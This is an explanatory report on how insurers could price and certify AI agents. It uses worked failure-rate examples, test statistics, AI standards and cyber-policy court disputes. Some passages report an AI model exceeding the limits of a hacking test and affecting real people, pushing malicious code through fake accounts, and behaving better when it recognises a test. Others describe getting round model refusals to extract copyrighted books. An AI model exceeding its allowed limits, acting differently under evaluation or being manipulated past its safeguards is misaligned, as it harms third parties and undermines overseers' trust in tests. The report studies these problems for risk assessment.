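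The factors are not independent either, so an underwriter can count the same effect twice. Suppose a filter cuts an agent's failures from 20 to 10 per 100,000 conversations. A performance evaluation of the finished agent will measure the lower rate. If the insurer then gives a 25% discount for having a filter, it charges as if the rate were 7.5. The hardware chain's sprinklers caused the same problem by lowering both its schedule rate and its claims. An underwriter can also count the sector twice by estimating severity from claims against banks and then adding a surcharge for banking.

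An underwriter could avoid most of this by applying the formula to each kind of loss separately and adding the results. The adjustment for system specifications would then cover only what the tests didn't measure, such as how quickly staff can shut the agent down.

### Two agents built on the same model

In this invented example, two companies each have a customer service agent built on the same foundation model. Agent A has better filters and clearer instructions than agent B. For both, 1% of failures become claims, and the average claim costs $20,000.

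| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Failures per 100,000 conversations | 2 | 20 |
| Failures a year | 20 | 200 |
| Claims a year | 0.2 | 2 |
| Expected loss | $4,000 | $40,000 |

If fixed expenses are $1,000 and 25% of the premium goes to variable expenses and profit, as in the earlier software example, the premiums would be $6,667 for A and $54,667 for B. An insurer that couldn't tell the agents apart would have to charge both companies $30,667, and A's owner would probably go without insurance.

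Waiting for claims would not settle the matter quickly, because B has about a 14% chance of having no claims in its first year, and A has an 18% chance of having at least one.

Testing could reveal the difference in failure rates, but not the other two figures. If 3% of failures became claims instead of 1%, both expected losses would triple. The agents might also fail in different ways. If A's failures were mostly serious and 10% of them became claims, compared with 1% of B's, A would cost as much to insure as B despite failing a tenth as often.

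The example also shows why it may be wrong to multiply the expected loss by an accumulation loading. A loading of 1.5 would add $2,000 to A's expected loss and $20,000 to B's. But a fault in their shared model that no filter could catch might cost both companies the same amount.

### How many trials would it take?

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials of an agent that fails with probability *p*. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3, so

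*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 2 per 100,000, the tester needs 3 / 0.00002 = 150,000 clean trials.

Agent A would probably not pass this test. Its failure rate is exactly 2 per 100,000, so it would fail three times on average in 150,000 trials and have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, an agent would need a failure rate of about 0.15 per 100,000.

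Telling A from B is much easier. In 40,000 trials, A would average 0.8 failures and B would average 8. If the insurer gave the lower price to agents with three failures or fewer, A would qualify 99% of the time and B only 4%.

If each trial costs 10 cents to run and check, the longer test would cost $15,000 and the shorter one $4,000. Agent A's owner would save $24,000 a year by paying its own price instead of the shared one, so either test would be worthwhile if the company needed it only once. But Trout and colleagues recommend repeating tests regularly, and say that some standards already require them every quarter. At that rate, the shorter test would cost $16,000 a year, still less than the saving, but the longer one would cost $60,000.

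These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the tester notices every failure. If someone produces 150,000 trials by rewording 500 questions 300 times each, and the rewording never changes the result, the test provides only as much evidence as 500 trials. Finding no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below 600 per 100,000. If the software that checks the answers misses half of the failures, 150,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper limit of 4 per 100,000, not 2.

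Current tests may be much smaller. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, AIUC's standard puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks. Even 5,000 ordinary trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 60 per 100,000, which is three times agent B's rate. Simulated attacks serve a different purpose, since they can find serious weaknesses without measuring how often ordinary customers will run into them.

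### What each kind of test can show

Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. They can help an underwriter spot an unusually inaccurate model or see whether models are improving. But agents A and B use the same foundation model, so a benchmark of that model would give them identical scores, even though one costs ten times as much to insure. Global Reinsurance reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers current evaluation methods unfit for underwriting. Benchmarks can also make models more alike as developers compete for high scores. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the broker's Ed Pocock says that this "risks erasing useful differentiation between systems".

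A performance evaluation tests the finished agent, including its filters, instructions and access to company records, on tasks like those it will face, so it is the best of these tests for estimating frequency. For the hardware chain, a tester might replay thousands of real customer questions and count the wrong answers. The test should include long conversations as well as single questions, because an agent may become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

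In red teaming, testers try to make the agent do something harmful, such as reveal another customer's address. Their success rate depends on how hard they try, so an insurer can't treat it as a claim frequency. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To use the result in a price, an insurer would also have to estimate how many attackers there will be and how persistent they are.

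Red teaming can only show that the worst possible failure is at least as bad as the worst one the testers found, because a better attacker may find something worse. Trout and colleagues say that red teaming helps identify the upper limit of severity, but a cap on what the agent may spend is stronger evidence of that limit.

Testers can also use chaos testing on systems in which several agents work together. They introduce a fault on purpose, for instance by making one agent send false data to the others, and see whether the rest of the system contains the error or acts on it. The result helps an underwriter judge how large a loss could become.

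### Extracting a book from four models

An AI model that reproduces copyrighted books could expose its developer to lawsuits. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to make four commercial models do this. Their test revealed large differences between the models, but those differences are hard to interpret.

The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If it refused, they tried variations of the instruction with odd spellings, capital letters and word orders until one worked. They then kept asking the model to continue until it refused, reached the end or used up the budget. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

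| Model | Share of the book extracted | Altered instructions tried |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Trout and colleagues cite this study as evidence that comparable models can carry very different legal risks, and attribute most of the difference to safeguards. But Ahmed and colleagues make no claim about which model is riskier overall, because the table shows one run per model and they used different settings for each. They also tested eleven copyrighted books, and in most of those experiments they extracted 10% of the text or less. Two of them, Cooper and Koyejo, also worked on the report by Trout and colleagues.

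Safeguards may not be the only cause either. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used 200 books to test 14 models that anyone can download. The amount memorised varied by model and by book, so two developers with identical filters could still have different risks.

An underwriter would also have to decide which column of the table matters more, which depends on whether the insurer is more worried about determined attackers or ordinary users. Claude produced the most text, but only after the researchers had got round its refusals, so it looks worst if the worry is determined attackers. Gemini and Grok complied straight away, so an ordinary user might be more likely to get long copyrighted passages from them. GPT-4.1 did well on both measures, at least with this book.

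### What usage records can add

Usage records show what an agent does at work rather than in tests. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get these records from foundation model providers and cloud companies, much as motor insurers get mileage from a device in the car. The records could include how many requests a firm sends, which version of the model it uses, whether it has turned on the provider's filters, and how often they block something. They could also show which tools an agent uses and whether a person really approves its riskier actions.

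The number of requests is a better measure of exposure than revenue, but it doesn't reflect that some requests are riskier than others. Suppose an agent handles 1 million conversations a year, of which 10,000 end in a refund, and all claims come from those refunds. If the number of refund conversations doubles and the rest stay the same, the expected loss doubles, but the total number of conversations rises by only 1%. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing each monitored task instead of the AI product. An insurer would look at the customer, the kind of task, the agent's recorded actions and the value of what it could damage. For a risky task, the insurer could require a human review, confine the agent to a test environment or stop it.

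Insurers can also use usage records to see when a customer starts using its agent for something new. If a bank's agent used to answer questions about opening hours but now often discusses investments, the risk has changed even if the number of conversations hasn't. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance* suggests that monitoring could partly replace the missing claims history. The firm expects insurers to judge how good a customer's monitoring is, not just whether it exists.

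A firm can easily miss failures in its own records. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins described earlier by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. That search missed a set of transcripts, where Anthropic found the fourth case in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. Few insured businesses could afford a search that large.

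### Why good test results may not mean few claims

To set prices from test results, an insurer needs evidence that AI agents with better scores later have fewer or smaller claims. Joerg Proeve, a consultant who used to work at a cyber insurance firm, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that he has not seen anyone demonstrate this publicly. He adds that test results aren't independent when the insurer does the testing. An insurer that pays the claims has good reason to test honestly, but firms such as Armilla and AIUC rely on other insurers to bear the losses.

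Insurers could check whether scores predict claims once they have enough customers. If claim rates differed as much as those of agents A and B, ten agents of one kind would have about 2 claims in a year and ten of the other about 20, a difference unlikely to be due to luck. But if the better agents averaged 0.2 claims a year and the worse ones 0.3, an insurer would need about 400 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year.

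A score may be misleading if the test didn't resemble the agent's real work. Suppose an agent fails in 1 in 1,000 conversations about refunds and 1 in 100,000 other conversations. If refunds make up 1% of the test, its measured failure rate is about 2 per 100,000, the same as agent A's. If refunds make up 20% of its real conversations, its failure rate in use is about 21 per 100,000, slightly worse than agent B's.

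Tests can also overstate the risk of ordinary use. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test and affected real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An underwriter couldn't use that rate for a shop's chatbot, because AISI had set the model a hacking challenge, given it internet access, and run it without the safeguards in Anthropic's general release models. Even for the same challenge, 43 runs are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

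Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose an agent fails 2 times in 100,000 when it recognises that it is being tested, and 20 times in 100,000 when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes a real customer for a test, its failure rate in testing will be 3.8 per 100,000, less than a fifth of its rate in use.

Nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this had affected a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic and AISI also disagree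 about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026). An insurer could reasonably charge less for the newer models if better training explains the improvement, but not if they were only better at recognising tests.

Even an accurate result can soon go out of date. Ahmed and colleagues finished their experiments in mid-September 2025, and by the end of November Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's ordinary interface. A provider may also change a model without telling the businesses that use it. Suppose agent A performs as tested for three months, then an update makes it as unreliable as agent B for the other nine. Its expected loss for the year would be

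0.25 × $4,000 + 0.75 × $40,000 = $31,000

The insurer would have priced the policy for a loss of $4,000. The policy could prevent this by requiring the firm either to report updates and repeat the tests, or to keep using the tested version until someone has tested the new one.

Finally, the insurer may not be able to run the tests it wants. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes Gallagher Re's concern about models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations. Limited access matters most to an insurer covering the developer. An insurer covering a shop can still test the shop's chatbot, though it may not be able to find out why the chatbot fails.

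### What METR could and could not establish

METR, a US research organisation that tests AI models, has seen more of a leading developer's confidential evidence than most insurers could expect to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions.

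The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Confidential access to examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is the kind of finding an underwriter would hope to get from such access.

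Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check whether the report had left anything out. Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

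An insurer would also struggle to set a price from a conclusion that the risk is low. On a $1 billion policy, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a total loss has an expected cost of $1 million a year, while a 1 in 100,000 chance has an expected cost of $10,000. Many people would call both risks low. And if the risk is low because current models can't do much harm yet, the estimate may not hold for the next model.

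METR got more access for a different assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive unpublished data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. An insurer reading the published version would have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

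### Why firms withhold evidence, and how they might share it

Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Smaller firms have trade secrets too, such as the instructions that make their agent better than a rival's.

Lawsuits give AI suppliers another reason for secrecy, as they do for companies hit by cyberattacks. If the hardware chain's supplier had a test report showing that its chatbot gave dangerous advice about chemicals, the injured customer's lawyer could use it as evidence, and the supplier's own insurer might use it too. Browne Jacobson warns that "known issues" in monitoring data could lead to disputes over whether a policy pays and whether the policyholder described its risk honestly.

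Insurers sometimes prefer not to look for weaknesses either. Proeve says a cyber insurer that finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it may face a claim for professional negligence. This risk could be greater with AI, because AI weaknesses are harder to define and often have no simple fix.

Proeve suggests putting an independent organisation between the insurer and the firm, as a credit rating agency stands between borrowers and lenders. In one version, the organisation would inspect the firm's logs and test its agent in confidence. It would then tell the insurer the estimated failure rate, the number of trials, the version tested and the worst failure found, without passing on the logs or the agent's instructions.

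The policy could also state that the insurer may not refuse a claim because of a weakness the firm disclosed, unless the firm lied about it or broke a promise to fix it. But a contract between a firm and its insurer generally can't stop a court from ordering the firm to show documents to an injured customer. Stronger protection would require legislation, which could make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

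A reviewer that keeps evidence secret can at least disclose whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous incident database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. This could help insurers learn which failures are common and which safeguards stop them. It wouldn't help them choose between agents A and B, because the reports wouldn't identify the firms.

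Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether the tests work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine. Cotra is mainly concerned with losing control of AI, a risk with no settled methods of measurement, but the point also applies to insurance. If an independent tester published its methods, and insurers published how firms with different scores had fared, other researchers could check, without seeing any firm's logs, whether the scores predicted claims.

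## What makes a requirement clear enough to underwrite against?

A requirement is a condition that a system or firm must meet to obtain cover or a given price. It helps an insurer set prices only if two competent assessors would usually agree on who meets it, and if those who meet it have lower losses. Any two surveyors in 1800 could have agreed on a ship's age, but the age rule rewarded poor construction. Firms with "good management" probably do have fewer losses, but underwriters who judge management by instinct will disagree about which firms qualify.

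In the opinion piece *Insurers are using AI*, Arnold, the founder of an Australian firm, argues that underwriters can assess only controls that someone has defined and opened to review. Arnold wants insurers to specify the safeguards first, then charge according to which ones each system has in place.

### What a certificate is worth

In this invented example, 200 firms apply for insurance. Half are careful, with an expected loss of $20,000 each, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $80,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart expects to pay $50,000 per firm. It could instead rely on one of two certificates.

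| | Sharp test | Vague test |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms that pass | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Careless firms that pass | 20 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Average expected loss of certified firms | $30,900 | $48,300 |
| Average expected loss of the others | $73,300 | $65,000 |

For the sharp test, the certified average is

(90 × $20,000 + 20 × $80,000) / 110 ≈ $30,900

An insurer can justify charging firms that pass the sharp test 38% less than the average price for all firms. It can justify charging firms that pass the vague test only about 3% less, because nearly all the careless firms pass it too.

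Firms can still have a reason to get a vague certificate even when it raises their costs. Suppose an assessment costs $5,000 and the insurer has no expenses. A firm with the certificate pays about $53,300 in total, compared with $50,000 if the certificate didn't exist. But once it exists, a firm without it pays $65,000, so each firm is better off getting it.

Even the sharp test may not be sharp enough, because a careful firm would pay 55% more than its own expected loss, and many firms would rather go uninsured. If only 5 careless firms passed instead of 20, the average expected loss among certified firms would fall to about $23,200, which is 16% above a careful firm's. If the 10 careful firms that failed had passed instead, the average would fall only to $30,000. The insurer therefore gains much more from failing careless firms than from passing more careful ones.

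Disagreement between assessors weakens any test, because a firm that fails can try another assessor. If assessors agreed, a firm that failed once would fail again. Suppose instead that each assessor reads the rules differently, so that a careless firm has a separate 20% chance of passing with each one. With three attempts, 49% of careless firms pass, along with almost every careful one, and the average for certified firms rises to about $39,700.

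### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a policy requires that an AI agent "has safeguards against manipulation". One firm could meet this by adding a sentence to its agent's instructions telling it to ignore suspicious requests, and another by working on its defences for a year. Trout and colleagues compare this kind of wording to asking whether a car has brakes. It is more useful to ask whether the car can stop within a given distance.

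To make the promise useful for pricing, the insurer has to settle six details in advance.

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System and version | The firm tests one agent and uses another |
| Measurable threshold | Assessors disagree about how good is good enough |
| Test method | A firm gets a better score by choosing an easier test |
| Independent checker | The firm marks its own work |
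| Expiry date | The result describes a system that no longer exists |
| Consequence of a breach | The firm and the insurer learn after a loss that they expected different things |

An invented requirement with all six might read:

> The insured's refund agent is version 4.2, with the model, instructions and tools listed in the schedule. A tester with no financial interest in the result will draw 2,000 attacks at random from the latest edition of the named library and try each one once. An attack succeeds if the agent pays a refund that the customer is not owed or reveals another customer's details. The agent passes if no more than 10 attacks succeed. The result expires after 90 days, or sooner if the insured changes the model, instructions or tools. If the agent fails or the result expires, the insured must switch off automatic refunds until the agent passes. The insurer will not pay for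 manipulated refunds that the agent makes while automatic refunds should be off, but all other cover continues.

Two testers would nearly always agree about an agent well within or well outside the limit. An agent passes more than 99% of such tests if attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, and about 1% of them if attacks succeed 1% of the time. But an agent right on the limit of 0.5% passes about 58% of the time, so two testers would disagree about it almost half the time. Testing with more attacks would make such borderline cases rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

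The score lets the insurer compare agents fairly because every tester tries equally hard, but like other red teaming results, it doesn't measure claim frequency.

### Minimum requirements and graded scores

Insurers use a minimum requirement to decide whom to cover and a graded score to decide what each customer pays. The rule above is a minimum, so an agent that fails against one attack and an agent that fails against nine both pass, and without a score their owners pay the same. Trout and colleagues point out that certified agents can also differ greatly in the losses they could cause. An agent that trades for a brokerage can lose far more than one that summarises documents inside a law firm, even if both have the same model and safeguards.

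A minimum requirement gives a strong reason to improve to a firm just below it, but no reason to a firm already above it. A score can reward every improvement, as long as the insurer knows roughly how much each one is worth. Trout and colleagues imagine a single score for AI agents, modelled on the grades for towns' fire protection. It would reflect how up to date an agent's safeguards are, how it performs in stress tests, and how well the firm monitors it and manages AI risk.

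Adding such things together lets good paperwork make up for bad test results. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the four parts is worth 25 points.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 25 | 15 |
| Monitoring | 25 | 15 |
| Safeguards | 20 | 20 |
| Stress tests | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 75 |

Both firms would pay the same, although A's agent does badly under attack. The Insurance Services Office has a similar problem with towns that have good fire crews but little water, and it deducts points for the imbalance. An AI insurer could also deduct points, or it could require a minimum stress test result and use the score only for firms that reach it.

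A rule also stops helping insurers set prices once every customer meets it. If all 200 firms hold the certificate, the certified average is $50,000 again, and the underwriter learns nothing from asking about it. The rule may still have been worthwhile if it reduced losses. If careless firms had to install better filters to pass, and the filters cut their expected loss from $80,000 to $50,000, the average for all firms would fall to $35,000. But the underwriter would still have to raise the threshold or find another rating factor to tell the $20,000 firms from the $50,000 ones.

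### When security answers end up in court

Insurers sometimes check whether a customer met a requirement only after a loss. In April 2022 Travelers issued a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The limit was $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). ICS's chief executive had signed a form stating that the company used multifactor authentication for remote access to email and for administrators' accounts, among other things.

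In May, ransomware attackers got into one of ICS's servers. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used multifactor authentication to protect only its firewall, according to H-ISAC's health care security newsletter, *Hacking Healthcare* (2022). In July, Travelers sued to rescind the policy, which would treat it as if it had never existed. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers argued it would not have issued the policy if it had known about the limited protection.

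H-ISAC thought Travelers seemed to have a strong case, but the parties never argued it out. In August they jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start. Insurance Journal reports that they agreed it would pay nothing to "any person or entity". Anyone the attack had harmed therefore also lost the chance to be paid from it.

The requirement in this case was fairly clear. An assessor can quickly check whether a server asks for a second proof of identity, but Travelers discovered the gap only after the attack. An independent check in April would have let ICS fix the problem or buy a different policy. Rescission was a severe consequence because it removes cover for every kind of loss, including those that multifactor authentication could not have prevented.

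Columbia Casualty's dispute with Cottage Health System, a hospital operator in Southern California, involved looser wording. In 2013 the medical records of about 32,500 patients became accessible on the internet. Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit and more than $1 million for lawyers and other costs. It had reserved the right to demand the money back, and it then sued Cottage for all of it.

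Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) lists Cottage's "yes" answers to questions about whether it replaced factory settings so that its systems were "securely configured", whether it installed security patches within 30 days, and whether it required suppliers to have safeguards "at least as good as your own". Columbia alleged that a server still had factory settings that let anonymous users in, and that some of Cottage's software was so old that no patches existed for it.

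The policy excluded losses that involved any failure to "continuously implement" the controls in Cottage's application. A separate condition made all cover depend on Cottage maintaining those controls. Read literally, that condition could have let Columbia refuse a claim because Cottage had installed a patch on the 31st day, even if the patch had nothing to do with the loss.

The exclusion had an exception for employees who carelessly bypassed a control. This also left room to argue about whether an employee who forgets to change a factory setting has bypassed a control or whether the control never existed. Columbia Casualty Company alleged that the controls had been completely absent.

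The courts spent years on other questions. A federal court dismissed Columbia's first lawsuit in 2015 because the policy required mediation or arbitration first. The ruling did not address whether the exclusion was acceptable (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in 2016. The court paused that case because of a related one in state court, and Columbia was still appealing the pause in May 2017, according to Sistrunk (2017) in *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*.

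An AI policy could easily cause the same kind of dispute. Suppose a firm states that "a person reviews the agent's refunds". After a large loss, the insurer finds that one employee was approving 400 refunds an hour, or one every nine seconds. The firm says this counts as a review, but the insurer disagrees. They would have less to argue about if the policy required a named employee to approve each refund above $200, limited each employee to 30 approvals an hour, and required the firm to record them.

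### How four standards treat invented answers

Insurers can use requirements that others have written. Trout and colleagues compare four sets of rules that insurers could use for AI agents. AIUC publishes one of them, AIUC-1, and employs three of the authors, including Trout. The authors disclose this and say that the other co-authors checked the comparison for accuracy and fairness but take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than its rivals.

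The differences are easiest to see with a single hazard. AI systems sometimes hallucinate, meaning they make up facts, such as a refund policy that doesn't exist. The table follows Trout and colleagues' account.

| Standard and publisher | What it asks for on invented answers | Sets a pass mark? | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 (International Organization for Standardization) | No mention of them. The firm must define and document how it checks that its system works | No | Probably every five years |
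| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Names the problem "confabulation" and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI (Cloud Security Alliance) | A general rule on checking outputs, which covers invented answers | No | Not known |
| AIUC-1 (AIUC) | Filters that compare answers with sources, citations for users, and outside tests | Yes | Every quarter |

The publisher of ISO 42001 has no connection with the Insurance Services Office, which grades fire services. A firm can get a certificate for any of these except the NIST framework, which is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency.

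Suppose the supplier of the hardware chain's chatbot documents a plan to read ten answers a week, and a rival documents a plan to test 10,000 a month. Both could satisfy the ISO 42001 rule. An underwriter would learn that each supplier has a process for checking its system, which is useful, but not which chatbot makes up more answers.

Auditors can apply some rules consistently without learning much about the system's reliability. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tells auditors to check whether a firm has updated its policies in the past 12 months as a result of a review. Two auditors would probably agree on the date of the last update, but a firm could update its policies every year and still have an unreliable chatbot.

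AIUC-1 is the most specific of the four. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces one AIUC-1 rule, which requires outside experts to test for invented answers at least every three months. The test report must describe the method, the findings and the firm's progress in fixing problems. AIUC may have changed the rule's wording in a later quarterly update.

The rule as reproduced there, however, sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. A chatbot that invents 1% of its answers and another that invents 10% could both have a suitable report. Trout and colleagues say that certification depends on reaching certain benchmarks, so an underwriter would need to see those as well as the rule.

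Other parts of AIUC-1 are closer to checking whether a safeguard exists than how well it works. Prediction Guard, a company that sells filters for invented answers, says AIUC-1 accepts "code or configuration showing groundedness validation" as evidence for its rule on such filters. That proves a firm has a filter, but not that the filter catches many invented answers. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several rules that begin "implement safeguards", for example to prevent the system from leaking confidential information. Unless the accompanying tests supply the details, these rules have the same weakness as "has safeguards against manipulation".

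The security specialist Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the firm seeking a certificate decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. The firm also chooses its auditor, he adds, and auditors who want repeat business may be tempted to go easy on it. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent and model version the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

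Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. They are partly right, since AIUC could lose its insurance partners if certified agents had many claims. But those partners bear the losses, which weakens AIUC's incentive to be strict.

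The British standards body BSI audits firms' policies and procedures for AIUC-1. In October 2026 the AICPA, which represents American accountants, announced a joint certification with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. More outside scrutiny could make auditors stricter, but it can't show that certified agents have fewer claims.

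### Do specific rules go out of date too quickly?

The more specific a rule is, the sooner it goes out of date. A list of 2,000 attacks from January may include none of the methods that criminals use in June. Trout and colleagues say standard-setters must either revise a standard as fast as the technology changes or use vague phrases such as "state of the art", which give firms and auditors little guidance.

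They estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double fifteen times between revisions made every five years, but less than once between quarterly revisions. A rule can also refer to something that other people keep up to date, so that the test changes without anyone rewriting the policy. The invented refund rule does this by using the latest edition of an attack library.

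Frequent changes to a requirement also cause problems. An agent that passed a test in January may fail it in April because the attacks got harder, even if the firm that owns the agent has changed nothing. The result is useful to the insurer, but when the firm signs the policy, it needs to know whether it must meet each new version of the test. Trout and colleagues propose giving firms time between two rounds of an audit to fix what the first round finds. Firms that don't fix the problems could face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal.

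Scores from different versions of a test are also hard to compare. If an agent fails 4 attacks in one quarter and 8 in the next, it may have got worse or the test may have got harder. Testers could tell the difference by repeating some of the old attacks each time.

### What if firms train to the test?

A firm may improve its score without making its agent safer. In the certificate example, suppose half of the 80 careless firms that fail the sharp test learn to pass it but remain just as careless. The average expected loss of certified firms rises from $30,900 to $44,000. An insurer that doesn't notice will lose about $13,100 on each certified firm.

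Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only while the test was running. On the road, some of the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The rule had a precise limit and a standard test method, yet the cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads.

AI insurers face a similar danger, since some models behave differently when they detect a test. Insurers can reduce this danger by keeping the test questions secret. A requirement has to specify how the tester chooses the attacks, but the firm doesn't need to know which ones to expect. Testers can also hide test questions among real customers' messages and check a sample of the agent's ordinary work.

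Training to a good test isn't always bad. If a supplier expects questions about dangerous chemical mixtures and so makes its chatbot refuse to recommend them, customers will be safer. Training to the test does harm when getting the chatbot to memorise the answers costs the supplier less than fixing the problem.

### Would broad principles work better?

Some people want insurers to rely on broader rules. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should offer full coverage of AI risks only to firms with a sound system for managing them. Such a system would include checking data, testing for bias and attacks, and planning for incidents. Insurers could base their requirements on existing guidance, such as the NIST framework.

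Broad principles suit a technology with so many uses. A limit on manipulated refunds is irrelevant to a system that reads X-rays, but the makers of both systems should know what could go wrong and who will deal with it. Principles also cover dangers that nobody has yet written a test for. A firm that cares only about its refund score might ignore everything else its agent could do wrong. Small firms may also be unable to afford a different test for every use of AI.

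But an underwriter can't easily use principles to compare firms. Two firms may both have "robust" risk management on paper, and assessors may disagree about what the word means. Cyber insurers asked firms about their safeguards and lowered premiums for those that had them. The OECD piece cites this as a success, but firms' answers were often unreliable, and insurers had little evidence of which safeguards reduced claims.

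An insurer can use principles to choose the specific requirements. It might first ask a firm to identify the most expensive mistakes its agent could make, as in a good risk management framework. For the shop's chatbot, these might be improper refunds and dangerous advice about chemicals. The insurer would then set a test and a threshold for each, and leave the less important risks to the firm's judgement. The X-ray system would have different tests, but each requirement would specify a version, a method and an expiry date.

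Insurers shouldn't simply turn whatever the firm writes into policy conditions, as Columbia did with Cottage's answers.

### Has anyone checked an AI standard against claims?

No published study appears to compare the claims of firms certified under an AI standard with those of similar uncertified firms. AIUC-1 and STAR for AI date only from 2025, and ISO 42001 from 2023. Trout and colleagues expect the early years of auditing to reveal "which controls actually reduce losses" and which tests best predict claims.

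An insurer might not need to follow many firms to learn whether a certificate predicts claims. If claims average $500,000 each, about 6% of the firms that passed the sharp test in the certificate example would have a claim in a given year, compared with 15% of the others. With about 230 firms in each group, the insurer would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year. For the vague test, the rates would be about 10% and 13%, and the insurer would need about 1,600 firms in each group for the same chance. If an insurer follows hundreds of firms and finds no difference, the certificate probably doesn't justify much of a discount.

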